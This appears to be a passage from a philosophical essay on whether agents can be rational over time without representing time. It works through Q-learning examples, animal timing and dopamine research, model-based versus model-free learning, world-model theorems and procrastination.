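Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller who never gets tired, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes Moriarty's beliefs and desires but leaves Holmes's preferences, meaning his dispositions to act, as they were. Holmes now wants Irene Adler to be in danger and believes that a certain plan would achieve this, yet he still acts to keep her safe. Since his preferences haven't changed, the theorem assigns him the beliefs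 and desires he has lost.

The theorem does not assume that no real mind could work like this, though that may be true. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise notes that these theorems give no indication that the probabilities they construct match a person's actual degrees of belief.

An economist could avoid the problem by defining utilities as whatever numbers the theorem assigns. Meacham and Weisberg object that anyone with utilities in this sense would maximise them automatically, so it would be pointless to say that people ought to. People whose preferences violate the theorem's conditions would have no utilities at all, and experiments suggest that most people's preferences do violate them.

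Anyone who thinks that people often choose rationally over time has good reason to reject the awareness requirement, but not to accept as-if maximisation instead. A stronger version of as-if maximisation would also cover the choices a person would make in other circumstances. The saver who copies her father would fail this version, because she would keep paying in 300 when it was no longer the best amount. But a saver who always did exactly what an excellent adviser told her would pass, and it is not clear whether the rationality would be hers or the adviser's.

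## Can a system learn to maximise over time without representing time or the total?

An agent with no adviser can still learn to choose well by trial and error. Some reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn this way, are simple enough to work through by hand, so we can check exactly what a learner has to store and whether any of it represents time.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced one family of these algorithms, temporal difference learning, in the 1980s. According to *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, it extends an older psychological theory of how animals learn to expect rewards. The learner corrects each prediction using the next one, so it need not wait to see how everything turns out. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins devised in 1989, applies this idea to actions. For each action in each situation, the learner stores a number, its learned value. After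 every action, it changes that number by this rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward + discount factor × best next value − old value)

The best next value is the highest value the learner has stored for any action in the situation it has just reached. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the new estimate of the action's value and the stored one. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this gap that the learner closes. At a rate of 1, the new estimate replaces the old value.

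### Three trips past the fork

At the fork, the left path gives 5 units immediately and the right path gives 10 after two further steps. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, all values start at 0, and the learner takes the right path every time.

On the first trip, it gets nothing at the fork or the middle step, and the values ahead are still 0, so the values at those two places don't change. At the last step it receives 10, and the value there becomes 10. On the second trip, when it moves from the middle step to the last, the value of the middle step becomes 0.9 × 10 = 9. On the third trip, the value of going right at the fork becomes 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

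| | Going right at the fork | Middle step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After trip one | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After trip two | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| After trip three | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

If the learner also goes left once, it will store a value of 5 for that path. It can then choose correctly by picking the path with the higher value.

The discounted-utility formula also gives 8.1, but the learner never calculated 0.9² or considered what would happen two steps later. Each update used only the reward it had just received and the values for two neighbouring places. The reward of 10 affected the choice at the fork because its influence moved back one step on every trip.

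This works for longer paths too. Once the values have settled, each one equals the reward for that step plus 0.9 times the next value. If we substitute the same expression for each later value, we get r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …, with δ = 0.9, which is the discounted sum of all the rewards to come. So if the rewards measure utility, a learner that adjusts each value to fit its reward and the next value ends up with the total that economists say it should maximise.

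### When Q-learning is sure to succeed

The example made learning easy by sending the learner down the right-hand path. If the learner had gone left first and then always picked the action with the highest value, it would have had a value of 5 for the left path and 0 for the right, so it would have kept going left and never found the 10.

The learning rate of 1 also simplified the example. If the 10 is there only 60 per cent of the time, this learner will value the last step at 10 after a trip when it finds the 10 and at 0 after a trip when it doesn't. A lower rate averages over many trips but slows learning. At a rate of 0.5, the value of going right doesn't pass 5 until the sixth trip, even if the 10 is always there.

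Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that Q-learning's values converge on the correct ones under certain conditions. A learner that then picks the action with the highest value is following the best policy, meaning the best rule for what to do in each situation. The conditions are:

- There are finitely many situations and actions, and the learner stores a separate value for each pair.
- The chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and action, not on how the learner got there.
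- The rewards have a limit on their size, and the discount factor is below 1.
- The learner never stops trying every action in every situation.
- The learning rates for each action shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. Rates of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition.

Discounting helps explain why the values converge. Suppose that an action taken in a given state always has the same outcome, and that every stored value is wrong by at most 10. The learner updates all the values once, at a learning rate of 1. The rewards it uses are exact, and it multiplies the next values by 0.9, so the new values are wrong by at most 9. After 22 rounds, every value is wrong by less than 1. If the first guesses are worse, the learner needs more rounds.

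The proof puts no limit on how long the learning takes. Learning from experience can be slow. Allen and Carroll's simulated savers, who used a different method, needed millions of years to find a good rule. The proof also doesn't cover learners that estimate their values with a neural network, as many modern systems do, because these don't store a separate value for each situation and action.

### If that is what rationality is

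Brown analyses reinforcement learning algorithms to reach a conclusion about rationality. The argument is conditional, and we can set it out like this:

1. Suppose that representing time takes mental representations that are about time, and that sensitivity to time is not enough.
2. Suppose also that being rational over time consists in maximising total expected discounted utility.
3. A reinforcement learner can maximise that total without having any representations that are about time.
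4. So, given both suppositions, an agent could be rational over time without representing time.

The learner at the fork illustrates the third step. The conclusion is only that such an agent is possible, so the argument doesn't depend on any person or animal having learned this way. Someone who finds the conclusion absurd could take that as a reason to reject one of the suppositions, for example by saying that rationality over time must involve more than maximising.

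The first supposition is also controversial. In *Temporal Cognition in Apes*, Kaufmann and Viera (2026) contrast it with the philosopher Tyler Burge's more generous view, on which a creature represents time if its sensitivity to time works together with its representations of other things. The amakihi, a Hawaiian bird, returns to a flower after the nectar has had time to refill. On Burge's view the bird represents time, because its timing guides where it expects to find food. Kaufmann and Viera think this is too generous, because the bird might just have an internal process that makes it expect food at the flower after a while. But if Burge is right, a learner that represents places and values them by how soon they lead to rewards may well represent time too.

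### A model of the present

Hoerl and McCormack (2018), in *Thinking in and about time*, distinguish two ways of dealing with a changing world. A creature capable only of temporal updating keeps a model of its surroundings as they are now. When something changes, the creature updates the model, which then contains no record that things were ever different. A creature capable of temporal reasoning has a model that includes other times, so it can think about when things happen, in what order, and whether they are past or still to come. They argue that animals and infants have only temporal updating, and that human adults have both.

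In *Temporal updating, temporal reasoning, and the domain of time* (2019), a later reply to critics, Hoerl and McCormack give the example of a dog that buries a bone and comes back to dig it up. The dog might remember burying the bone, believe that buried bones stay where they are, and conclude that the bone is still there. Or it might have come to represent a bone at that spot and simply kept doing so.

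Temporal updating is reliable only if the creature learns about changes in the order they happen. Suppose someone moves sweets from a red box to a blue box and then to a green one. If a child can only update, and she sees a film of the second move before a film of the first, she will think the sweets are in the blue box. To realise they are in the green box, she has to work out which move came last. Psychologists have given children tasks of this kind, and Hoerl and McCormack suggest adapting them for animals.

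A model of the present can easily include a learned value. In an experiment by Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath, ravens chose between a small piece of food and a tool that would open a box containing something better. They took the food more often when they had to wait 15 minutes for the box than when they could go straight to it. This looks as if they were thinking about how far in the future the better reward was. Hoerl and McCormack point out that the ravens that didn't have to wait had also just walked past the box, so its nearness in space might explain the difference. But even if the delay mattered, the ravens had to learn about it by waiting, and that experience may have made the tool less valuable to them, just as two further steps make the 10 worth 8.1 at the fork.

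According to Hoerl and McCormack, an adult can also think of her life as a timeline and decide how she wants good things spread along it. This is most useful for choices she won't get to make again, such as whether to have children. The learner at the fork needed three trips to find out what the right path was worth, so its method is little help to someone who will pass the fork only once.

### A leaking tap and a water clock

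Some philosophers doubt that even animals can manage with a model of only the present. In *No doing without time*, Pan and Carruthers ask how a hummingbird learns when to return to a flower. The bird drains the flower, returns after 20 clicks of an internal clock and finds it full. It drains the flower again, returns after 10 clicks and finds it almost empty. If the bird can represent time, it can remember that the flower takes between 10 and 20 clicks to refill. If it can't, Pan and Carruthers find it mysterious that the bird learns to wait for 20.

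Hoerl and McCormack reply that the bird need only associate some states of its clock with a full flower and others with an empty one. When the clock reaches 20, the bird starts to represent the flower as full. How the clock comes to match the flower is a separate question, but on either account the bird has to learn the match through repeated visits.

Pan and Carruthers also argue that animals compare how fast they are getting food in one place with how fast they usually get it elsewhere, and that a rate is an amount per unit of time. Hoerl and McCormack answer that a driver who sees on her speedometer that she is over the limit can slow down without thinking about where the car was a moment ago.

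Kaufmann and Viera argue that replies like these are always available. Any creature that keeps time must have some process that changes with time, so we can suppose that it has merely learned to associate its actions with states of that process. They therefore look at how flexibly the creature uses the process. If a leaking tap fills a bucket once a day, someone who waters her basil whenever the bucket is full will water it every 24 hours, even if she never thinks about time. Someone else might use the same bucket as a clock, taking a half-full bucket to mean that 12 hours have passed, timing other jobs with it, and combining its readings with distances to work out speeds.

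The learner can't divide the 8.1 at the fork to find out how long half the journey takes, use it to time anything else, or combine it with a distance. Kaufmann and Viera treat flexible use as evidence that a creature represents time, but they don't claim that every creature that represents time must show it. In this case, though, we know everything this learner stores, and the delay appears there only through its effect on the values.

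Kaufmann and Viera's evidence of more flexible behaviour comes from wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast, which compete with other animals for ripe figs. The chimpanzees leave earlier and travel faster when the fig trees are further away, so they arrive at about the same time each morning. They keep moving their nests, so they often face a new combination of nest, tree and route. Kaufmann and Viera conclude that the chimpanzees combine information about time with information about the journey. A Q-learner that stored a separate value for each combination of departure time, nest and tree would have to learn about every new combination from scratch.

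### What 8.1 stands for

The learner can represent the total without representing time. Its choice at the fork doesn't show whether it represents the total, because it would also go right if the two values were 2 and 1.

The way the learner updates its values gives a better reason to think that the 8.1 represents a total. Suppose someone squares all the learner's values, so that going right is worth 65.61 and going left is worth 25. The learner still goes right. But after three more trips at a learning rate of 1, the value of going right is 8.1 again. The update rule returns this number to the discounted total, even though any larger number would have led to the same choice. It also makes sense to say that the number can be wrong. When the learner is first learning the path, the value of going right is still 0 after the second trip, which is a poor estimate of what the path offers.

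This is a modest kind of representation. The learner can use the 8.1 to choose between paths and to correct the values of places that lead to the fork, but it can't identify which rewards went into the number or work out a total for a path it has never tried. Masset and colleagues also point out that, while a learner is still learning, a low value may mean that a reward is small or far away, or only that the learner hasn't encountered it often. For example, at a learning rate of 0.5, the value of going right is about 5.3 after six trips, and a learner with much more experience would store the same value for a path worth 5.3.

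A learner that represents the total while it is learning can also stop representing it once it knows what to do. Suppose we delete all its numbers and leave only the instruction "at the fork, go right". Nothing in it now corresponds to 8.1, but it will make the same choice as before for as long as the paths stay the same.

Evolution might produce the same instruction without any individual learning it. If some animals always go left and others always go right, and those that go right have more offspring, eventually most animals will go right. They will choose as a maximiser would, though no animal will have stored a total.

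A system can maximise over time without representing either time or the total. Q-learning is a clear example only of maximising without representing time, because it reaches the best policy by estimating totals, even if it never adds up a list of future rewards.

### Time hidden in the states

Some critics think this kind of learning involves time in a way that has been overlooked. Hayman and Huebner (2019) argue in *Temporal updating, behavioral learning, and the phenomenology of time-consciousness* that recent models of reinforcement learning suggest temporal updating must have at least a minimal temporal structure.

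The Q-learning rule does have some structure of this kind. When the learner reaches the middle step, it has to correct the value of going right at the fork, which it has just left. It must therefore keep track of both where it was and where it is. If it confused the two, it would correct the values of later places using those of earlier ones, and the 10 would never affect the choice at the fork.

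Hayman and Huebner also consider what it is like to experience time. If a creature experienced a moving object only as present, they say, each moment would contain a static object, and nothing would join these moments into an experience of motion. Hoerl and McCormack reply that a creature may need to gather information over time to detect something, without representing time as a result. They discuss a 1932 experiment in which a fighting fish saw brief flashes of a picture of another fish. It attacked only when there were about 30 flashes a second. Its visual system must have combined several flashes, but the fish then represented a rival, not a series of flashes.

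The same reply works for the Q-learner. It uses an earlier and a later situation to correct a value, but the value doesn't represent either situation as earlier or later. Reinforcement learning requires the learning process to have a temporal structure, but Brown's argument concerns what representations are about.

In the fork example, each step was a different place, so the learner could tell from its location how far away the reward was. The problem is harder for a rat that hears a short tone and gets food ten seconds later, because its surroundings are the same two seconds after the tone as nine seconds after. The proof for Q-learning assumes that what happens next depends only on the present situation, so it applies only if the rat's situation includes how long it has been waiting.

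Most models deal with this by assuming that the animal has a chain of internal states, one for each moment after the tone. The value of the food can then move back along the chain just as it moved back along the path. *Learning to Express Reward Prediction Error-like Dopaminergic Activity Requires Plastic Representations* points out that an animal can't know in advance which sights and sounds will lead to food, so every one of them needs its own chain before any learning takes place. If a reward comes after the end of a chain, the animal can't connect it with the cue. If there are 100 possible cues and each chain covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second, the animal must start life with 10,000 states.

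*A Rescorla-Wagner drift-diffusion model of conditioning and timing* similarly criticises such models because they tend to "simply postulate" these timing features without explaining how they arise. So the algorithms explain how an animal could learn what a delayed reward is worth, but they assume that it can keep track of the delay.

This doesn't mean that the animal represents the delay. In the simplest version of these models, the state for five seconds after a tone has nothing in common with the state for five seconds after a light. A rat that learned what to do five seconds after the tone would have to learn it again for the light. It could not use either state to time anything else, so each chain of states is more like a set of cues tied to one signal than a general-purpose clock.

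Other models use durations more directly. *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) describes a model in which a single state can last for any length of time, and the learner keeps an estimate of how long it has been there. If it has spent d moments in a state, it multiplies the reward and the value of the next state by δᵈ. The calculation therefore includes a number for the duration. If the learner could also use that number for other purposes, it would be hard to deny that it represented time.

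In their simulations, the speed of learning also depends on which states the learner has. They suppose that when a tone stays on until the reward arrives, the animal treats the wait as one recognisable state, but when the tone stops early, it treats the silence as any of 10 or 50 states that it can't tell apart. Each of these states gets only a share of the learning, so the simulated animal takes longer to learn what the tone is worth. Real animals also learn more slowly when there is a gap between the tone and the reward.

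### Several discount factors in one brain

The firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain closely resembles the prediction error in temporal difference learning. The neurons respond to an unexpected reward, and once an animal has learned that a cue predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead. Psychologists disagree about how well such algorithms describe learning as a whole, and Collins found that people in some simple tasks may not learn values at all.

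*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports a circuit that seems to calculate this kind of error directly. When the researchers stimulated neurons that feed into dopamine neurons, the dopamine response first rose and then dipped, and the dip was larger overall than the rise. The ratio between their sizes determines the discount factor, so an animal with such a circuit could discount the future without representing a discount factor.

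Brains seem to have several discount factors, whereas standard models use one for the whole animal. Masset and colleagues trained eight mice to recognise four smells that predicted water after about 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 and 9.4 seconds, and recorded the activity of 50 dopamine neurons. The neurons responded less to smells that predicted longer waits, and the response fell much faster in some neurons than in others. Constant discounting, with a different factor for each neuron, fitted the responses better than hyperbolic discounting did. The neurons' discount factors also tended to stay the same in a second task.

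Other species show similar variety. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that dopamine signals in different parts of the rat striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, reflect rewards over different time horizons. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals between presumed dopamine neurons* describes one neuron in a monkey whose activity fitted a discount factor of 0.66, and another whose activity fitted a factor of 0 and so reflected only immediate rewards.

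With more than one discount factor, a brain can hold information about timing that a single value loses. Suppose a learner at the fork stores one value using a factor of 0.9 and another using 0.5:

| What lies ahead | Value at 0.9 | Value at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.1 at once | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 9 after one step | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| 10 after two steps | 8.1 | 2.5 |

The values at a discount factor of 0.9 are all the same, but the values at 0.5 are not. The ratio between a reward's two values depends only on the delay, because doubling the reward doubles both. Once we know the delay, we can work out the size of the reward. With enough discount factors, the same approach can recover a series of rewards and when each will arrive.

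Masset and colleagues used this method to estimate, from the mice's neurons, how soon each smell predicted water would arrive. Their estimates were more accurate than when they assumed that every neuron had the same discount factor. In simulations, they also found that learners with several discount factors could indicate when a reward would come, regardless of its size and before they had finished learning its value.

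This shows that the neurons carry information about timing, but not that the mice represent time. The researchers knew each neuron's discount factor and used it to calculate the timing themselves. To show that the mice represent time in the sense Brown's argument assumes, they would need evidence that something in the brain extracts the delays and uses them, preferably for more than one purpose. But the findings make it less safe to assume that animals, like the simplest learner, have only a single number for the future.

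### How consistent parts make an inconsistent whole

Having several discount factors can also make an agent inconsistent. Kurth-Nelson and Redish built a simulated learner out of many smaller learners, called micro-agents. Each micro-agent had its own discount factor, and the larger learner chose its actions by adding up the values the micro-agents gave to each action.

Two micro-agents are enough to cause a problem at the fork, for example if one has a discount factor of 0.2 and the other has one of 0.9.

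| | Left, one step before | Right, one step before | Left, at the fork | Right, at the fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 0.2 | 1 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Factor of 0.9 | 4.5 | 7.29 | 5 | 8.1 |
| Sum | 5.5 | 7.37 | 10 | 8.5 |

The impatient micro-agent always values the left path more highly, and the patient one the right. But one step before the fork, the impatient one gives both paths such low values that it barely affects the sum, so the agent as a whole plans to go right. At the fork, the 5 is immediate, so the impatient micro-agent values it fully and the agent as a whole goes left.

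With many micro-agents whose factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward d steps away is

∫₀¹ δᵈ dδ = 1/(1 + d)

This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often find in people and animals. Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that a few dozen micro-agents came close to it, and that 200 matched it almost perfectly. When they included more impatient micro-agents, the whole learner discounted faster, as smokers, problem gamblers and people who abuse drugs tend to do.

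The result depends on each micro-agent keeping its own values. If they all shared one stored value for each step, their discount factors would average to 0.5 every time the value moved back a step, so a reward three steps away would get a weight of 0.5³, or one-eighth, instead of one-quarter. The learner would then discount at a constant rate and keep to its plans. Kurth-Nelson and Redish suggested testing this by comparing one long wait with several short ones that add up to the same length, since a learner with shared values should discount much more over the short ones.

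An agent of this kind can change its mind without making a mistake. If a person's brain stores values separately and adds them up when she chooses, she could plan to save next month and then spend the money when the month comes, even though each value was a correct estimate of the future.

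## What can an agent do by representing the future?

The learner at the fork has stored a value of 8.1 for going right, which is correct as long as there are 10 units at the end of the path. Suppose someone carries the learner straight to the last step, where it finds only 4 units. Going right is now worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 4 = 3.24, so the learner should take the 5 units on the left.

At first, the agent still goes right when it returns to the fork. It is model-free, which means it acts on stored values and does not predict what its actions lead to. The visit changes its value for the last step to 4, but its values for the middle step and for going right at the fork stay the same. Going right therefore still has a value of 8.1, compared with 5 for the other option.

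On that trip, it updates the value of going right using the value of the middle step, which is still 9, so the value of going right stays at 8.1. It then moves on to the last step, and the value of the middle step falls to 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. On the second trip it goes right again, and the value of going right falls to 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24. On the third trip, it goes left.

| | Going right at the fork | Middle step | Last step | Next choice |
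|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | Right |
| After the visit to the last step | 8.1 | 9 | 4 | Right |
| After trip one | 8.1 | 3.6 | 4 | Right |
| After trip two | 3.24 | 3.6 | 4 | Left |

This learner has a learning rate of 1, so it makes only two bad trips. At a rate of 0.5, it would make five.

A model-based agent predicts the results of its actions and compares them before it acts. It stores that going right leads to the middle step, that the middle step leads to the last, and that the last step gives a reward of 10. After the visit, it replaces the 10 with a 4. At the fork it works out that going right is now worth 3.24, so it goes left on the first trip.

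The difference is greater if the reward then goes back up. Suppose someone restores the reward of 10 and carries both agents to the last step to see it. The model-based agent goes right on its next trip. The model-free learner still has a value of 3.24 for going right, so it keeps going left and won't discover its mistake unless it sometimes tries the path that looks worse.

Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, explain why a model-free agent cannot simply correct its stored value when it receives new information. The value is a sum, and the agent has not stored the parts, so it can't tell which part to change. A saver guided only by her unease has the same problem when she reads that her pension will pay out less than she expected.

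The model-based agent can also count the steps between the fork and the reward, so it has information about the delay that nobody could recover from the 8.1. It represents particular future events, though a strict critic might say that it represents only their order and not how long anything takes.

An agent does not have to represent the future at the moment of choice. Kool, Cushman and Gershman describe a learner called Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*. Dyna uses a model to rehearse, and updates its stored values as if the rehearsals were real. After finding the 4, it could rehearse the trip from the fork twice while resting. It would then reach the fork with a stored value of 3.24 and could go left without predicting anything.

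### Spoiling the food

Anthony Dickinson and other psychologists have used the same logic to find out whether rats predict the results of their actions. As in the experiment that Butterfill describes, they teach a rat to press a lever for food, take it away from the lever and put it off the food by making it ill, and then return it to the lever. The lever produces no food during this test, because otherwise the rat could learn by trial and error that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

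A rat that predicts the food should press the lever less once it dislikes the food, but a rat that acts on a stored value should press as much as before, since it has never pressed the lever and got something it disliked. Drummond and Niv report that rats press much less after moderate training, such as four daily sessions, but carry on pressing after extensive training, such as fifteen sessions.

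Butterfill's rats had not yet found out that they disliked the sugar, but the rats in *Stimulus control of habits* had several days to find this out, and they ate less and less of it. In the test without food, they still pressed the correct lever for each signal as often as rats that liked sugar did. They pressed less only when the lever began to produce sugar again, much as the learner at the fork changed course only after further trips.

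Brain damage can shift rats from one pattern to the other. According to Drummond and Niv, damage to one part of the striatum makes rats respond to the loss of value even after extensive training, whereas damage to a part of the frontal cortex makes them ignore it even after moderate training. Both results would be hard to explain if a single process controlled the lever-pressing.

Long training does not always produce a habit, however. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed less for alcohol if they had just had access to it, even after at least 100 sessions. A rat can also use habit and prediction within seconds of each other. Bernard Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the rats were full, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. Drummond and Niv suggest that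 the rats relied on predictions for the chain but not for the lever because predictions are more reliable close to the outcome.

A rat that stops pressing a lever must have some information about what the lever produces. But it need not represent when the food will arrive or add anything up, because a single thought of an unpleasant food is enough to make it stop.

### Two ships and two planets

In a devaluation experiment, the value of the food changes once. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task in which values keep changing, so they could compare the two kinds of learning over about 200 rounds per person. Researchers now often call it the two-step task.

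Kool and colleagues describe a later version with a story about space travel. A person chooses one of two ships. Ship A flies to planet A 70 per cent of the time and to planet B otherwise, while ship B does the reverse. On each planet, the person chooses between two aliens, each of which has some chance of giving her treasure. These chances drift slowly, so she has to keep learning.

The informative rounds are the ones in which a ship goes to the less likely planet. Suppose she thinks each planet pays off half the time. She takes ship A, lands on planet B and wins, so she raises her estimate for planet B to 60 per cent. If she uses a model of where the ships go, she can work out what each is now worth:

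- Ship A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53
- Ship B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

She should therefore switch to ship B, which is more likely to take her back to planet B. A simple model-free learner would raise the value of ship A, because taking it led to a win, and would be more likely to take it again.

Daw and colleagues tested 17 people and found signs that they used both model-free and model-based values. On average, people were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a reward, but the effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual destination. When the researchers fitted a model that mixed the two kinds of value, the median weight was 61 per cent on model-free values and 39 per cent on model-based ones.

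Later work has made both halves of this result less secure. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that a learner can seem to plan when it doesn't. It could learn the rule "after a win on planet A, take ship A", and a similar rule for each other result. It would then switch ships in the right rounds without predicting where either ship would go. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version of the task that prevents this by occasionally swapping the ships' usual destinations, so that no fixed rule keeps working.

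People can also plan while appearing not to. Suppose someone wrongly believes that a ship will repeat whatever route it flew last. If she takes ship A to planet B and wins, she will choose ship A again because she predicts that it will go back there. Her choice looks model-free, but she made it using an incorrect model. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that many people misunderstood the task. When the researchers gave people more detailed instructions, the choices showed little, if any, simple model-free influence. These instructions took the form of a story (*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*).

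Planning doesn't earn people more in the original task either. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the best model-based agent won 55.7 per cent of rounds and the best simple model-free agent won 55.8 per cent. Random choice would win half. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reported that, among 197 participants, those who planned more did not win noticeably more. So a person who didn't plan in this task was not being irrational.

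Kool and colleagues describe a redesigned task in which people who planned more earned more. When the experimenters multiplied the rewards by five in some rounds, people planned more in those rounds. In the original task, where planning brought no benefit, the higher stakes made no difference. People therefore seem to weigh the benefits of planning against the effort. Planning takes effort, and people who had to hold two numbers in mind during the original task showed almost no sign of planning.

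If people calculated whether each bit of planning was worthwhile, they would face a regress, because they would also have to calculate whether that calculation was worthwhile. Kool and colleagues suggest that people avoid this by learning through trial and error how worthwhile planning is in a given kind of task. They would then use this stored value to decide whether to look ahead, without having to look ahead to make that decision.

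### Reading a model off an agent's choices

A model-free learner can do well at the fork as long as nothing changes and it has only one goal. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent does well enough on a wide enough range of goals, its choices must encode a predictive model of its environment, however it was built or trained. This model is an estimate, for each situation and action, of the chance that each possible situation comes next.

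The proof makes several assumptions:

- There are finitely many situations and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any situation to any other.
- The chances of what happens next depend only on the present situation and action, and they never change.
- The agent can see exactly which situation it is in, and it doesn't choose at random.
- People can give it any goal that consists of up to n subgoals in order, where n is at least 2, or an either-or choice between such goals.
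- Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

The proof uses the agent's choices between bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time. The agent must press the button ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: that the door opens at most k times, or that it opens more than k times. If k is 6, the door will open more than 6 times with a probability of 0.65, so the best agent commits to "more". If k is 7, the probability of more than 7 openings is only 0.38, so it commits to "at most". Someone who sees the agent switch from "more" at 6 to "at most" at 7 can infer, without seeing the door, that it opens between about 65 and 74 per cent of the time.

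Longer goals allow better estimates. If p is the true chance, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, suppose an event happens half the time and an agent does only half as well as the best possible one. If the agent can handle goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. With 10,001 subgoals, it is at most 0.01. But an error of 0.01 is large for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, so the agent may not need to know much about rare events.

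The multi-step goals are essential. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next move without its choices revealing anything definite about these chances.

Real agents don't achieve every goal equally well. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated world with 20 situations and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a good model of that world from the agents' choices, and the model became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see everything. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proved similar results for agents that do well only on average, but found that an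 agent needs to distinguish only what its tasks test. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) examines which parts of the environment an agent must model accurately when it is better at some goals than others.

None of this conflicts with the success of Q-learning, which maximises a single total. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, showed that the best policy for one such total contains n log m bits of information about a world with n situations and m actions, if every possible world is equally likely beforehand. For 20 situations and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model would need 1,900 separate probabilities. Maximising one total over time therefore requires some information about the world, but far less than a full model.

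The theorem also does not show that an agent uses its model, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. A table could list the best first move for each bet about the door. An observer could work out from it that the door opens about 70 per cent of the time, but nothing in the table stands for that number or makes it available for any other use. Explicit representation requires more than information that an observer can extract. But a table for every possible goal would be impossibly long, because the number of goals grows extremely fast as they get longer. An agent that can cope with most of them probably has something more compact, and a usable model is a good candidate.

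Even a usable model would not make the agent aware that it is maximising, because the model covers what leads to what and need not include how good anything is. For example, the agent could know everything about the door without having a view on whether it should be open. In the theorem, people give the agent its goals and it succeeds by reaching them, so it needs no utilities, discount factor or total utility.

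### Putting it off until Thursday

An agent that can predict the future may still fail to stick to a plan. Suppose a woman has to file a form before Friday. Filing takes 4 units of effort on the day she does it, and she loses 20 units if she misses the deadline. Each day she waits, there is a 5 per cent chance that something will prevent her from filing it at all. She is biased towards the present and counts everything after today at half its value, with no other discounting.

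On Sunday, she weighs the burden of filing on Monday at 0.5 × 4 = 2 and of filing on Tuesday at 0.5 × (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 20) = 2.4, so she plans to file on Monday. But on Monday the effort is immediate and counts as the full 4, while waiting until Tuesday counts as only 2.4. She puts it off, and does the same on Tuesday and Wednesday. By Thursday, when she would finally file, there is a 14 per cent chance that something has prevented her.

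She may do no better even if she predicts all this. On Monday, she can see that putting the form off means waiting until Thursday, but waiting has an expected cost of about 3.1, which is still less than the 4 for filing on Monday. If the daily risk were 10 per cent, waiting until Thursday would have an expected cost of about 4.2, and foresight would lead her to file on Monday.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that people can also form intentions about the future. If the woman decides on Sunday to file the form on Monday, she treats the matter as settled. She doesn't reconsider on Monday morning unless something relevant has changed, and she works out the details, such as where to find her documents. Such intentions let people with limited time for thought rely on decisions they have already made.

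*Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that accounts based on reinforcement learning cannot explain this. On those accounts, a person only ever decides what to do right now. Memory supplies facts about the world and past events, but it doesn't hold her to a decision. Yet people do manage to carry out unpleasant tasks early in the week when they could easily put them off. The abstract considers three explanations that a defender of reinforcement learning might give, and rejects them all:

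- If she files the form on Monday, that shows it wasn't really costly for her compared with her other options.
- She takes account of the growing risk, and adopts a general policy of not putting things off.
- By imagining the steps in advance, she joins them into a single routine.

The first explanation is weak because it rules out by definition that anyone resists temptation. The second works when the risk is 10 per cent a day, but at 5 per cent she needs some reason to follow the policy on a day when breaking it looks better. A routine might keep her going once she has started the task, but it is less clear why she would start on Monday.

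However, a defender could give a fourth explanation, in which her own decision becomes part of her situation. Suppose she has learned from experience that breaking a resolution makes her feel worse, by 2 units. On Monday, she then values waiting until Thursday at about −5.1 instead of −3.1, so she files the form. This is still reinforcement learning, but it works only if she remembers what she decided as well as what the world is like. The defender can therefore accept much of the abstract's account of memory, and would disagree mainly about why the remembered decision influences the agent.

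Another abstract for the same conference, *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, uses reinforcement learning to criticise Bratman. It defines planning as using a model to simulate what would follow from future decisions. On this definition, people choose ends and means together, because they have to simulate ways of reaching an end to find out how good it is. They don't first choose an end, stop deliberating and then look for means. For example, a person deciding whether to get a drink may already be considering how to reach for it.

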